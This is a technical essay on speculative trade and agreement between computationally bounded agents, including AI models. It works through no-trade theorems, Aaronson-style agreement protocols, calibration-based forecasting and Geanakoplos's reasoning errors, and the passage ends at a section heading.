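Trade happens only because of the outside reason. Without it, if q is above 0, the seller would accept only prices above 0.50, and a buyer who hasn't computed the bit stays out. The only buyers left know that the bit is 1, so the seller should ask for 1, and at that price the buyer gains nothing.

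Any profit the stronger agent makes also comes from money lost by buyers with an outside reason to trade. At q = 0.5 and a price of 2/3, a buyer who has computed a 1 gains 1/3. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is 1/12. A buyer with an outside reason pays 2/3 for a contract worth 1/2, losing 1/6 in money. This happens half the time, so the average loss is also 1/12, and the seller breaks even.

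Milgrom and Stokey left open why anyone would gather information if nobody can profit from it. In this example, the insurance buyers make it profitable. Suppose that computing the bit costs 0.1, and that an agent with no outside reason to trade can buy at the seller's lowest price. The agent will want the contract half the time, so computing the bit earns it an average of ½ × (1 − 1/(2 − q)) before costs. This is 0.25 when q is 0, 0.1 when q is 0.75, and nothing when q is 1. More agents would therefore pay to compute the bit until three-quarters of the buyers had done so and the price had reached 0.80. The remaining buyers would leave before that point unless the insurance was worth at least 0.30 to them.

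The seller can protect itself using only q and a line of algebra, without computing the bit, and if the buyer declines, it learns that the bit is 0. Other signals can be much harder to interpret. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent wins 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant sends it the product of two large primes and will reveal the number if the agent can factor the product. If we ignore the computation required, this conversation raises the agent's expected winnings from 1 to 100. If factoring takes too much computation, the conversation is worth roughly nothing. A strong agent's offers on a complicated contract, such as a derivative that is hard to value, could be just as hard for a weaker agent to interpret.

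### The right to refuse

An agent that can't interpret an offer can still turn it down. Tirole's proof suggests how to build an argument on this alone, though Tirole did not consider computing limits. The proof, which draws on work by the economist David Kreps, concerns a market in which the traders' money gains add up to zero and nobody has anything to insure. Each trader can stay out, so each must expect a gain of at least zero, whatever its private signal. Since the gains add up to zero, each expects a gain of exactly zero.

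To extend this, let each agent choose any program that its compute budget allows. One agent may have far more programs to choose from, but both can choose "always refuse", which is about as short and fast as a program can be. Suppose that an agent loses nothing by refusing, the bet is zero-sum, and the two chosen programs form a Nash equilibrium. Let U_A and U_B be the agents' expected gains under their common prior. If U_A were negative, A would do better by switching to "always refuse", so U_A ≥ 0. Likewise, U_B ≥ 0. Since U_A + U_B = 0, both are zero.

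Any friction then stops the trade entirely. If each trade incurs a fee, the agents' expected gains sum to minus the expected fees. If neither agent expects a loss, this sum can't be negative, so the probability of trade must be zero. Strict risk aversion has the same effect, because a strictly risk-averse agent takes a real gamble only if it expects to make money, and two agents who share a prior cannot both expect to make money from a zero-sum bet.

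The argument does not use partitions or require either agent to reconstruct the other's reasoning, and it holds however much larger one budget is than the other. However, it shows only that each agent's expected gain is zero when averaged over all signals. Tirole's traders expect zero gain after each signal, because each can refuse to trade whenever a particular signal looks bad. A bounded agent can do the same if its budget has room for programs of the form "carry on as before, but refuse after this signal". An agent already at the limit of its memory may have no room for the exception. It could then keep accepting bets that lose after some signals and win after others, provided that the gains and losses balance on average.

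The argument also assumes that the agents have reached an equilibrium. In *Will AI Trade?* (2025), Li and Deng drop this assumption and interpret the failure to reach an equilibrium as trade. Even out of equilibrium, an agent that always refuses to trade cannot lose, but it has to realise that refusing is better than what it is doing now.

### Misjudging who has computed what

The weaker agent has to know that it may be the weaker one. *Data as Commodity* (2025) models players who don't know this. In its game, a player with less information cannot conceive of an advantage that it lacks, and treats its better-informed opponent as a copy of itself. Each player works out an equilibrium of the game as it perceives it, and only the better-informed player can predict the other's move. In the hard-bit example, a seller like this believes that q is 0 and will sell at 0.51. If q is really 0.5, the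 contracts it sells are worth 0.67 on average, so it loses an average of 0.16 on each.

If the seller is wrong enough about the buyers, trade returns even when nobody has an outside reason to trade. Suppose the seller believes that q is 0.5 and offers the contract at 0.70, expecting a profit of 0.03. In fact, no buyer wants insurance. Buyers who haven't computed the bit stay out, and every buyer who accepts has computed a 1. The buyer gains 0.30 on each contract, and the seller loses the same amount. Both wanted the trade, and the seller did its algebra correctly, so its only mistake was its belief about the buyers.

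Being unsure of q harms the seller much less than being wrong about it. Because the probabilities of the two kinds of acceptance change in proportion to q, only the seller's average estimate of q matters for a single sale. A seller who thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 1 should charge the same 0.67 as one who is sure it is 0.5.

Both arguments also work only if the weaker agent judges its own strategies correctly on average. An agent can fail at this by stopping its reasoning too early. In Milgrom and Stokey's five-signal example, an agent at the middle signal might check only whether the other agent's own information favours the bet at each signal the first agent considers possible. It does, so the first agent concludes that the other's acceptance tells it nothing, and bets although its true chances are even. It has not considered how the other agent would interpret the first agent's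 acceptance.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks, including some where failure was costly. Every model was overconfident. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic, which led to worse decisions. This kind of error defeats the argument from refusal, since an agent can compare a bet with refusing sensibly and still misjudge the bet's value. More thinking did not clearly help, as reasoning models did no better than the others on multi-step tasks. Some but not all models became less overconfident after experiencing failures.

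Weaker models may be worse at this. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. If a model with a 40% chance of success overestimated that chance by 38 points and bet on itself, it would pay up to 0.78 for a ticket worth 0.40. This evidence is indirect, because predicting success at a task differs from valuing a trade, and using a small model differs from giving one model less time to think. Still, the refusal argument relies most on the weaker agent, and these results suggest that the weaker agent is less able to do what the argument requires. Robin Hanson has a theorem about agents that know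 they make errors of this kind.

Finally, the agents must share a prior about who can compute what. Suppose that each runs its own quick approximation of the bit. A's result is 1 and B's is 0, and both know this. Each believes that its own method is right 80% of the time and the other's 60%, with independent errors. A's odds that the bit is 1 are then

(0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) = 8/3,

which is a probability of 0.73. By the same calculation, B's probability is 0.27. At a price of 0.50, A wants to buy, B wants to sell, and each expects to gain 0.23. They can tell each other all of this and still want the bet. If they agreed that A's method was right 80% of the time and B's 60%, both would arrive at 0.73 and have nothing to bet on.

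This is the same kind of disagreement that Alice and Bob have about her signal. Two copies of one model could disagree in the same way about the value of an extra hour of thinking. If no common prior over the extended states then fits their posteriors, and the number of states is finite, Hellman and Pintér's result guarantees that there is a bet both copies want to make.

Experience can correct a wrong estimate of q. The seller who charged 0.70 expected two-thirds of its contracts to pay out, but all of them do. If its estimate were right, ten payouts in a row would have a chance below 2%, so it should soon suspect an error. A patient buyer can exploit this learning by buying many small contracts without computing anything, at a loss of 0.20 each, and then computing the bit for one very large contract.

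A buyer has no easy way to prove to the seller that it has not done a calculation. It can prove that it has factored a number by showing the factors, and it can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the seller that the number is the product of two primes without revealing them. Because the seller cannot rule out a hidden calculation in the same way, an honest buyer who wants insurance pays more on account of computing power that it may never have used. A trusted record of how much computation each agent had run would reduce this cost, if it also covered any help the agent had bought from others.

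## How agents with limited computing can reach agreement

Aumann's theorem applies once the agents' posteriors are common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), the economists John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis described a simple way to make them common knowledge. The agents take turns announcing their posteriors, and each updates on the other's last announcement. If the number of states is finite, they reach the same posterior after finitely many turns. This result leaves open how many turns they need and whether an agent with limited compute could work out its next announcement.

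### Taking turns

Suppose a contract pays 2/3 if one coin lands heads, and another 1/3 if a second coin does. (The example adapts one of Aaronson's.) Alice sees only the first coin, which is heads, and Bob sees only the second, which is tails. Alice is sure of the 2/3 and gives the other 1/3 an even chance, so she values the contract at 5/6. Bob values it at 1/3.

1. Alice announces 5/6. If her coin had been tails she would have announced 1/6, so Bob infers that it is heads and moves to 2/3.
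2. Bob announces 2/3. If his coin had been heads he would have announced 1, so Alice infers that it is tails and also moves to 2/3.

With finitely many states, the process always ends, because only finitely many announcements can rule any out. Once both agents have spoken without ruling anything out, their posteriors are common knowledge and must therefore be equal. But this argument alone allows an enormous number of turns. If each agent knows 100 bits that the other doesn't, there are 2²⁰⁰ states to rule out.

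Robin Hanson pointed out that in these conversations, unlike human ones, each agent should expect the other's next estimate to equal, on average, the one she has just given. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. From her point of view, Bob's next estimate must average 90%. It may be 85% or 95%, because he now has her estimate as well as his own evidence, but she should not expect him to move only to 15% out of respect for her judgment.

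### Why the conversation is short

Aaronson asks only for approximate agreement, meaning that the two estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ over the common prior. Alice and Bob can achieve this with at most 1/(δε²) announcements, however much either of them knows. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the maximum is 1,000 announcements.

To see why, let A be the estimate Alice announces and B be Bob's estimate after he hears it. Both depend on the state. Among the states where Alice would announce a given number, B averages to that number, and it follows that

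average of B² = average of A² + average of (B − A)².

If the estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ after an announcement, the last term is more than δε², so the announcement raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square can't exceed 1, and such an increase can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

The same argument works with variances, because the average estimate always equals the prior estimate. In the coin example, Alice's first estimate is either 1/6 or 5/6, which has a variance of 4/36. After hearing it, Bob's estimate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 with equal probability, which has a variance of 5/36. Bob's new estimate always differs from Alice's announcement by 1/6, and the variance increases by the square of that gap, 1/36. Each surprising announcement therefore increases the variance, which can be at most 1/4 for a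 quantity between 0 and 1. This limit is a quarter of the one used in the proof, so 250 announcements are enough at ε = δ = 0.1.

An announcement could still carry a lot of information in its decimal places. Aaronson avoids this by shrinking each message to two bits. His method uses an imaginary eavesdropper who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information. Alice and Bob can both calculate the eavesdropper's estimate, so each only has to say whether their own estimate is well above it, well below it or close to it. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), though the proof's constant is much larger. So for a fixed δ, about 1/ε² bits are enough. By contrast, calculating a typical function of their combined data, rather than just agreeing about it, would take more bits the more data they had.

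Some conversations take almost this long. In Aaronson's example, Alice and Bob each hold a long string of +1s and −1s. They are estimating a sum of products of neighbouring entries, taken alternately from the two strings. Alice's first announcement reveals her first entry, which lets Bob evaluate a product that he couldn't before. This moves his estimate by 2ε and creates a new disagreement. His reply does the same to Alice. They could have finished in two messages if each had sent the first few entries of their string, with more random noise added to each successive entry.

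### Imitating a Bayesian by sampling

So far, the agents can calculate any posterior instantly. Aaronson then limits their computing time, which he measures in calls to two subroutines. One evaluates the quantity at a given state. The other draws a random state from those that either agent would consider possible given its initial information.

The second subroutine is a strong assumption because it lets Alice sample from Bob's posterior as well as her own. Aaronson defends it by arguing that a state includes what both agents know, and that anyone who wonders what another person might be thinking already samples this way. This defence is weaker for two copies of a model with unequal compute budgets, because the copy with less compute may not be able to calculate what the other would conclude.

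Agreement alone is too easy a target, because two agents who ignore all their evidence and both say 1/3 agree immediately. Aaronson requires the agents to pass for perfect Bayesians. A referee with unlimited computing power, who sees both agents' information and the whole conversation, must be almost unable to tell the difference. The procedure works as follows:

1. Before the conversation, Alice draws K states from her own posterior. For each of these she draws K states that Bob would consider possible if it were true, then K states that she would consider possible at each of those, and so on. The resulting tree has as many levels as there will be messages.
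2. To make her first announcement, Alice averages the quantity over the first level of the tree and adds a small random error.
3. When Bob replies, she uses the deeper levels to estimate what he would have said at each of her sampled states. She gives more weight to the states that fit his actual reply, then averages again.

Bob does the same with his own tree. Without the random errors, Alice's exact estimate could lie so close to the border between two messages that she could not tell from any feasible sample which one to send.

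The number of subroutine calls doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Aaronson's formula gives more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls at ε = δ = 0.5, a very loose standard of agreement, and a number with about 30 billion digits at ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson conjectures that better procedures could reduce the exponent, perhaps to the order of 1/(δε²). Ignoring constants, that would still mean e¹⁰⁰⁰ calls at ε = δ = 0.1, a number with 435 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Agents who could directly sample states that fit the conversation so far would need less computation, because they would not have to draw states blindly and discard most of them.

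Unequal computing power makes almost no difference to this procedure. If Alice became a thousand times faster, she could add about 7 to an exponent of about 69 billion, which would reduce ε by less than one part in ten billion. Bob would still have to build his own tree at his own speed.

### Calibration instead of a common prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues drop the assumptions of a common prior and exact Bayesian updating. Their agents must run in polynomial time but can learn from experience. Each day, Alice and Bob see different data about a new quantity, such as whether a patient will recover, and take turns announcing forecasts of it until two in a row are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome.

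The central condition is *conversation calibration*. On the days when Bob has just said 0.5 in a given round and Alice replies 0.7, the outcomes must average 0.7. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for Bob's replies to Alice. In practice, the condition groups the other agent's forecasts into narrow ranges and allows small errors. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets it automatically, because its forecasts are right on average given the whole conversation. Conversation calibration requires this only given the last two numbers, so a simple learner can meet it too.

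This argument also relies on a quantity that can fall only by a limited amount, in this case the average squared forecasting error. On the days when Bob says 0.5 and Alice replies 0.7, the event happens 70% of the time. Bob's forecast has an average squared error of 0.25, and Alice's has 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Each disagreement larger than ε therefore reduces the error by more than ε², so such disagreements can't continue for long.

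Any forecasting model can be turned into an agent that meets the condition. Alice would do so in five steps:

1. She divides the interval from 0 to 1 into narrow ranges.
2. In the first round of each day, she announces her original model's forecast.
3. In each later round, she finds the range that contains Bob's last forecast. She keeps a separate small forecasting routine for every combination of round and range, and announces what the relevant one predicts.
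4. She stops when two consecutive forecasts are within ε.
5. Once she learns the outcome, she updates every routine she used that day.

The routines can be very simple. One that Collina and colleagues use chooses its forecasts from a grid of values. It finds two neighbouring values where past outcomes were on average at or above the lower one and at or below the upper one, and predicts either. It then records the actual outcome under whichever of the two values was closer to it. After T forecasts, a total change of at most 2√T + 1 would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, so the average calibration error shrinks towards zero as T grows.

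After on the order of 1/(δ³ε⁶) days, the agents agree within 2/(δε²) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of all days. The computation needed for Aaronson's simulation is exponential in the same expression, 1/(δ³ε⁶).

| ε and δ | Announcements between perfect Bayesians | Subroutine calls in Aaronson's simulation | Days of practice for calibrated agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 | a number with about 11,000 digits | 7 million |
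| 0.1 | 1,000 | a number with about 30 billion digits | 14 trillion |

The last column uses the constants in the proof. Fourteen trillion days of practice is also infeasible, even if each "day" is a forecast that takes a millisecond. But the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, and ordinary data would probably require far fewer days.

Collina and colleagues also cover agents who announce only which action they recommend. These agents need about 1/(δε) rounds, where ε now measures how much worse each agent thinks the other's recommendation is. A group of n agents needs at most 2n/(δε²) rounds, and only one of them has to be calibrated with all the others.

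### Trying it on language models

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested whether language models benefit from this kind of calibration. Two agents had to find a way through a 6 × 6 maze, and each saw a different half of the cells. They exchanged messages about the next move over several rounds. Some pairs named a move, while others gave a probability for each move.

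When the agents stated probabilities instead of naming a move, GPT-5 and two smaller models did about as well or worse, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each agent's stated probabilities, taking into account the previous message. With these corrections, the average success rate after four rounds at least doubled for all four models.

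Much of this gain may have come from a crude correction. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, replacing any forecast that favoured up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than this rule. The experiment is good evidence that these models' uncorrected probabilities are a poor basis for agreement, but weaker evidence that the models can use fine differences in probability.

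More communication did not make up for poor calibration. When Shi and colleagues passed on each agent's full response, including its reasoning, the two models they tested almost never succeeded, even though one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, could solve over 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole maze.

The paper also has a mathematical example in which probabilities convey more than choices. Suppose the chance of an event is

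0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃,

where each b is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. If they announce probabilities, Alice's first announcement is 0.7 or 0.3, which reveals b₁. Bob can then add the second term, and Alice the third, so three announcements give the exact chance. If they say only whether the event is more likely than not, b₁ outweighs the next term, and every message just repeats the first. In a quarter of cases they settle on the wrong answer.

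Accepting or refusing a bet at a fixed price is also a yes-or-no message. Agents who only make and answer such offers may therefore learn much less from each other than agents who exchange probabilities.

### Many agents and many questions

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents who have to agree about M quantities and who may start with different priors. (This is an earlier version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*.) Each quantity depends on a state with at most D possible values. If the agents have unlimited computing power, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

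MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one quantity, the bound is D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the work needed to construct a common prior. If 50 bits describe the state, D is about 10¹⁵, while the second term is only 10,000 at ε = δ = 0.1. Almost all the work therefore goes into constructing a common prior, and two copies of one model could avoid most of it.

The bound also grows quickly with the number of agents, and doubling N multiplies the second term by 128. This fast growth may be an artefact of the proof, since agents who already share a prior need far fewer messages. Aaronson's bound for N such agents is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message must take to get from one agent to another.

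Nayebi finds that agents with limited computing time and noisy messages can still agree with high probability, but that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and quantities. Nayebi concludes that agreement is intrinsically hard to scale. This sounds much more pessimistic than the calibration results, which don't assume a common prior either. However, Nayebi's agents have to agree without ever learning the right answer, while Collina and colleagues' agents learn it every day and may fail to agree on a small fraction of days. A market in contracts that settle quickly is closer to Collina and colleagues' setting, and a dispute about a distant or one-off event is closer to Nayebi's.

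### What approximate agreement leaves to trade on

When two agents' probabilities for an event differ by at most ε, their combined expected gain from a bet on it is at most ε per dollar of payout. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the event happens, and Alice and Bob's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. At a price of $50, Alice expects to gain $1 by buying and Bob expects to gain $1 by selling. Another price would divide the $2 differently but could not increase it, because the two expected gains always add up to the difference between their valuations. If ε is 0.02, a total fee of more than $2 on a $100 contract leaves no price that both would accept, assuming they have no other reason to trade. Risk aversion would reduce the gain further.

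This result is weaker than the no-trade theorem, which rules out any expected gain, but it assumes much less. The agents' final estimates only need to be close, for any reason. The agents do not need common knowledge or a common prior at the time of the trade.

The fee has to grow with the stake. With a flat fee of $2, the same pair would bet on a $1,000 contract, where their combined expected gain is $20. The agents also have to agree about the specific contract being traded. Agents who agree on the chance of rain tomorrow could still bet on how much will fall, so each new contract may need its own conversation. Nayebi's M is the number of such questions the agents must agree on.

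The limit doesn't hold in every case, because the protocols allow a fraction δ of conversations to end with the agents still far apart. The gap could then be as large as the full $100. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the average combined gain could be as high as 0.95 × $2 + 0.05 × $100 = $6.90. Even perfect Bayesians might need 12,500 announcements to reach this level of agreement.

A more serious problem is that these protocols assume honest announcements. If Alice plans to buy from Bob, she has a reason to announce a low number so that he undervalues the contract. Calibration gives Bob some protection, because he can see from her record if events she puts at 0.3 keep happening half the time. But she could build up a good record on small contracts and then lie about a large one, much like the patient buyer who makes many uninformed purchases before an informed one. The fee therefore prevents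 speculative trade between agents who have already talked honestly, but it doesn't give them a reason to be honest.

### Agreeing on a poor estimate

Two agents can also agree on an estimate that is far from the best one their combined information allows. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and a contract pays if the results differ. Each thinks the chance that it pays is 1/2, whatever their own coin shows. They agree immediately and neither learns anything from the other's announcement, although they would know whether the contract pays if they compared coins.

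A related weakness of the calibration algorithm described above is that it does not ensure that the agents pool what they know. After the first round, Alice's forecasts depend on Bob's last number and on past outcomes, but no longer on her own data for that day. The agents still agree quickly, and their final forecasts are at least as accurate as either agent's first ones.

*Collaborative Prediction* corrects this with a stronger requirement. Each agent's forecasts must be at least as accurate as those of any model, from some chosen class, that uses the agent's own data. As with conversation calibration, this must hold separately for each pair of consecutive forecasts. The agents' final forecasts are then as good as those of the best model in a class that uses both agents' data, provided the classes satisfy a "weak learning" condition. Under this condition, whenever a model that uses all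 the data can beat a constant guess, some model that uses only Alice's data or only Bob's can also beat it, at least slightly. Linear models satisfy the condition. A class of models that can compare the two coins does not, because each coin by itself doesn't help with the prediction. Collina and colleagues show that no weaker condition would be enough for their approach.

When agents exchange only their preferred actions, the action they agree on can be even worse. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems that a conversation of c bits could solve, but in which the agents immediately agree on an action with a utility of only 2^(−c/2), out of a maximum of 1. For c = 10, that is about 0.03. Agents can also agree and then disagree if they keep talking. In some problems with n possible observations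 per agent, they reach a *lasting* agreement only after a number of rounds proportional to n, even though an agent could send its observation directly in 20 bits when n is a million.

Bedaywi and colleagues propose that the agents stop aiming for agreement. Their algorithm groups each agent's observations into a small number of categories, chosen so that any short conversation would go almost as well if the agents knew only the categories. Each agent then reports its category. If a short and useful conversation exists, the algorithm takes polynomial time to find one that is nearly as useful but may be exponentially longer. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always avoid this increase in length if it has to match the best result exactly.

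When agents trade on a poor estimate, the main danger is a third agent with more computing power. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the $100 contract on a pseudorandom bit is worth $50. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since about half of such bits are 1, but an agent that has computed the bit gains $50 on every contract it trades with them. The $2 fee that keeps Alice and Bob from betting with each other hardly reduces this gain.

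Experience can correct this, as it can with the seller who misjudged its buyers. Forecasters that are calibrated given the other side's last message would learn to value the contract at close to $100 on the days when this agent wants to buy.

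## Reasoning errors that make losing bets look good

Unlike a calibrated forecaster, an agent that takes its own results at face value may not learn what usually happens when another agent wants to trade. It can then lose money on bets that look good to it every time. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, written in 1989) identifies the errors that have this effect. The agents in the paper share a prior and calculate expected values perfectly. Their only limitation is that they don't draw every conclusion from what they have learned or failed to learn.

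### A bet that looks good in every state

To put one of his examples in computing terms, suppose the state is a, b or c, with prior probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. An agent has two programs. One searches for a proof that the state is not a, and the other searches for a proof that it is not c. Each finishes quickly if the statement it is checking is true, and otherwise runs until it times out. The agent believes every proof but ignores timeouts. A partner offers the agent a bet in which it wins 1 in state b and loses 1 in state a or c.

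| State | Prior | What the agent proves | States it thinks possible | Gain it expects | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2/7 | not c | a, b | +1/5 | −1 |
| b | 3/7 | not a, not c | b | +1 | +1 |
| c | 2/7 | not a | b, c | +1/5 | −1 |

In state a, the agent has ruled out only c. It gives b a probability of (3/7)/(5/7) = 3/5, so it expects to gain 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. It accepts the bet in every state, but its average gain is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. A partner with the same prior and no programs always knows less than the agent, yet it expects to gain 1/7 by taking the other side, so it accepts too. Since both always accept, their acceptance is common knowledge.

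The agent's mistake is to ignore the timeout. In state a, the program that tries to rule out a times out. In state b, it would have finished, so the agent could infer from the timeout that the state is a. If the agent always reasoned this way, it would accept the bet only in b, and its partner would refuse. Geanakoplos compares such agents to Dr Watson, who fails to notice that the dog did not bark.

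Ignoring timeouts does less harm if the programs are unreliable. Suppose each program finishes with probability r when its conclusion is true, independently of the other. After one proof and one timeout, the correct odds of a to b are 2 to 3(1 − r), so the bet is still good if r is below 1/3. If the agent ignores timeouts and bets whenever it has at least one proof, its average gain is r(2 − 3r)/7. This is negative only if r is above 2/3, so an uninformed partner can profit on average only in that range.

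The agent would quickly discover the problem if it kept records. When it has only one proof, it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, but with fully reliable programs it never wins. It would notice this if it checked its forecasts separately for each combination of proofs. Its overall record alone would also show that something was wrong, but would not identify the problem.

### Which errors allow bets

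Geanakoplos describes an agent by the set of states it thinks possible at each true state. For Aumann's agents, these sets are the cells of a partition. For agents that make errors, the sets can overlap, and he considers five conditions on them:

- *Nondelusion*: the agent never rules out the true state.
- *Knowing that you know*: if the agent has ruled out a state, it would also have ruled it out in every state it still thinks possible.
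- *Nestedness*: if two of the sets overlap, one contains the other.
- *Balance*: one can give each set a weight, possibly negative, so that for every state the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. The same must be possible within any event that cannot happen without the agent knowing it.
- *Positive balance*: the same is possible without negative weights.

A partition meets all five conditions, because each state is in exactly one cell and every cell can have a weight of 1. The agent with the two programs meets only three, failing nestedness and positive balance. Its sets {a, b} and {b, c} overlap, but neither contains the other, so they are not nested. Balance requires each of these sets to have a weight of 1, since no other set contains a or c. This gives b a total of 2, so {b} needs a weight of −1 to bring the total back to 1, and positive balance does not allow negative weights.

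Different conditions rule out different things:

| To rule out | Every agent must meet nondelusion and |
| --- | --- |
| Common knowledge of different posteriors | balance |
| Common knowledge that both accept a speculative bet | positive balance |
| Any speculative bet in a Nash equilibrium | knowing that you know, and nestedness |

The conditions are both necessary and sufficient. If an agent violates any one of them, the disagreement or the bet occurs for some choice of prior, payoffs and error-free partners.

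Bets are harder to rule out than disagreements because the weights can be negative. Aumann's proof adds up one equation for each cell. If the sets overlap, a simple sum counts some states more than once, and the weights correct for this. An equation remains true when multiplied by a negative weight, so balance is enough for agreement. But an agent's willingness to bet gives only an inequality, "my expected gain is at least zero", and a negative weight reverses it. In the example, the gains over {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}, each multiplied by the set's probability, are 1/7, 1/7 and 3/7. All three are positive, but the weighted sum is 1/7 + 1/7 − 3/7 = −1/7, so the agent loses 1/7 on average.

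Geanakoplos cites Hyun Song Shin's suggestion that if agents know only what they can prove, their knowledge need only satisfy nondelusion and knowing that you know. Those two conditions imply balance but not positive balance, so such agents can't have common knowledge of different posteriors but can still make commonly known bets that lose money. The two-program agent is an example. Its acceptance of the bet is common knowledge, but the value it gives the bet is not, because that value is 1 in state b and 1/5 in the others.

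In another of his examples, the agent doesn't notice when it chooses to bet. Three states are equally likely, and a bet pays the agent −2 in a, −2 in b and 3 in c. The agent rules out a in state b, but nothing in the other states. In a and c, it expects to lose 1/3 and refuses. In b, it thinks b and c are equally likely, expects to gain 1/2, accepts and loses 2. It could have worked out that the state was b, because in c it would not have ruled out a. In b, the agent knows that the state isn't a but doesn't know that it knows this. Its sets are still positively balanced, so the bet cannot be common knowledge. The partner can profitably make the offer every time, but doesn't know whether the agent will accept.

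Some errors don't expose an agent to speculation. Nestedness corresponds to going through evidence in a fixed order, but getting further at some times than at others. The two-program agent could achieve this by first trying to rule out c, and trying to rule out a only if that worked. In state c, it would then stop after the first timeout with all three states still possible, expect to lose 1/7, and refuse the bet. It would still lose 1 in state a and win 1 in state b, so its average gain would be 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7. Running fewer programs would turn its average loss into an equal gain, even though it would still ignore timeouts, and the partner would no longer want the bet. Geanakoplos proves that more information never makes an agent worse off on average if the agent meets the three conditions in the table's last row, but can if the agent breaks any of them.

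### Errors that act like different priors

An observer could describe any of these agents as a perfect Bayesian with the wrong prior. The two-program agent behaves as if a proof of "not c" followed by a timeout were as common in state b as in state a, when it never happens in b. Two copies of a model could therefore share a prior and still bet as if they did not. This is consistent with Hellman and Pintér's result that a mutually attractive bet exists whenever no common prior fits the agents' posteriors.

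Agents may want to trade even when they have the same information. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), Alice and Bob have the same prior but do not update by Bayes' rule. Both are risk-averse, and each starts with 5 units of a good in each of three states. After the same public news, both prefer a trade that leaves Alice with 4.81, 5.30 and 4.81 units and Bob with the rest. Given their utility functions, both prefer this trade only if Alice gives the middle state a probability above about 39% and Bob gives it one below about 38%. Simpler kinds of public news would not give them a reason to trade.

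Market prices are another kind of public information that agents may not fully process. Geanakoplos points out that it is easy to calculate what a basket of goods costs, but much harder to work out from prices what the weather must have been around the world. His no-trade result for markets applies only to traders who make this harder kind of inference. He cites an example from his work with Pradeep Dubey and Martin Shubik in which traders with ordinary partitions speculate because they don't learn from prices.

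Geanakoplos's model is limited to agents whose errors do not depend on what other agents do, and who never realise that they are making them. He also concedes that one usual defence of Nash equilibrium, that players work out their strategies by pure logic, no longer applies. An agent that can foresee its own errors might restrict itself in advance. In Geanakoplos's interpretation, Odysseus does this when he has himself tied to the mast, because he knows that he will forget the warning about the Sirens when he hears them. An agent that expects to misread bets under time pressure could similarly set itself a spending limit while it still has time to think.

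### Stopping the reasoning early

An agent can also lose by reasoning too few steps about its partner. In the four-state bet used earlier to illustrate the no-trade theorem, A receives 3, −2, −3 and 4 from B in states 1 to 4. A's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and B's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Suppose that an agent taking zero steps considers only its own information, and an agent taking k steps assumes its partner takes k − 1. Agents refuse the bet if they are indifferent.

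| Steps A takes | B takes 0 or 1 | B takes 2 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | trade in states 1, 2 and 3; A loses 2/3 on average | no trade |
| 1 or 2 | trade in states 1 and 2; B loses 1/2 on average | no trade |
| 3 or more | no trade | no trade |

If A takes no steps, it always accepts, overlooking that B will refuse in state 4, where A would win most. If B takes one step, it correctly predicts that A will always accept and gains an average of 2/3 per trade.

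Taking more steps doesn't guarantee a larger profit. If B takes two steps and A takes none, B overestimates A and refuses a bet on which it would have gained 2/3. A strong agent can exploit a weak one only if it knows how weak the other is.

Whenever the two agents in the table trade, the loser has misjudged when its partner will accept. *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (Neeman, 1996) shows more generally that if each trader always responds optimally to the other's actual strategy, neither can strictly gain from a speculative trade, even if the trade is not common knowledge. For a money bet, this follows from each trader's right to refuse, as in Tirole's proof.

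Neeman notes that some models implicitly contain this kind of misjudgment, because their traders value a bet as if the other side were sure to accept. Trade is also possible if both traders are commonly known to be rational but can hold mistaken beliefs about each other's strategy. Neeman considers this a poor explanation of continuing trade, since traders would learn how others behave. The explanation seems more plausible for a single bet between two AI agents that have never met.

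### Disagreeing about whose reasoning is biased

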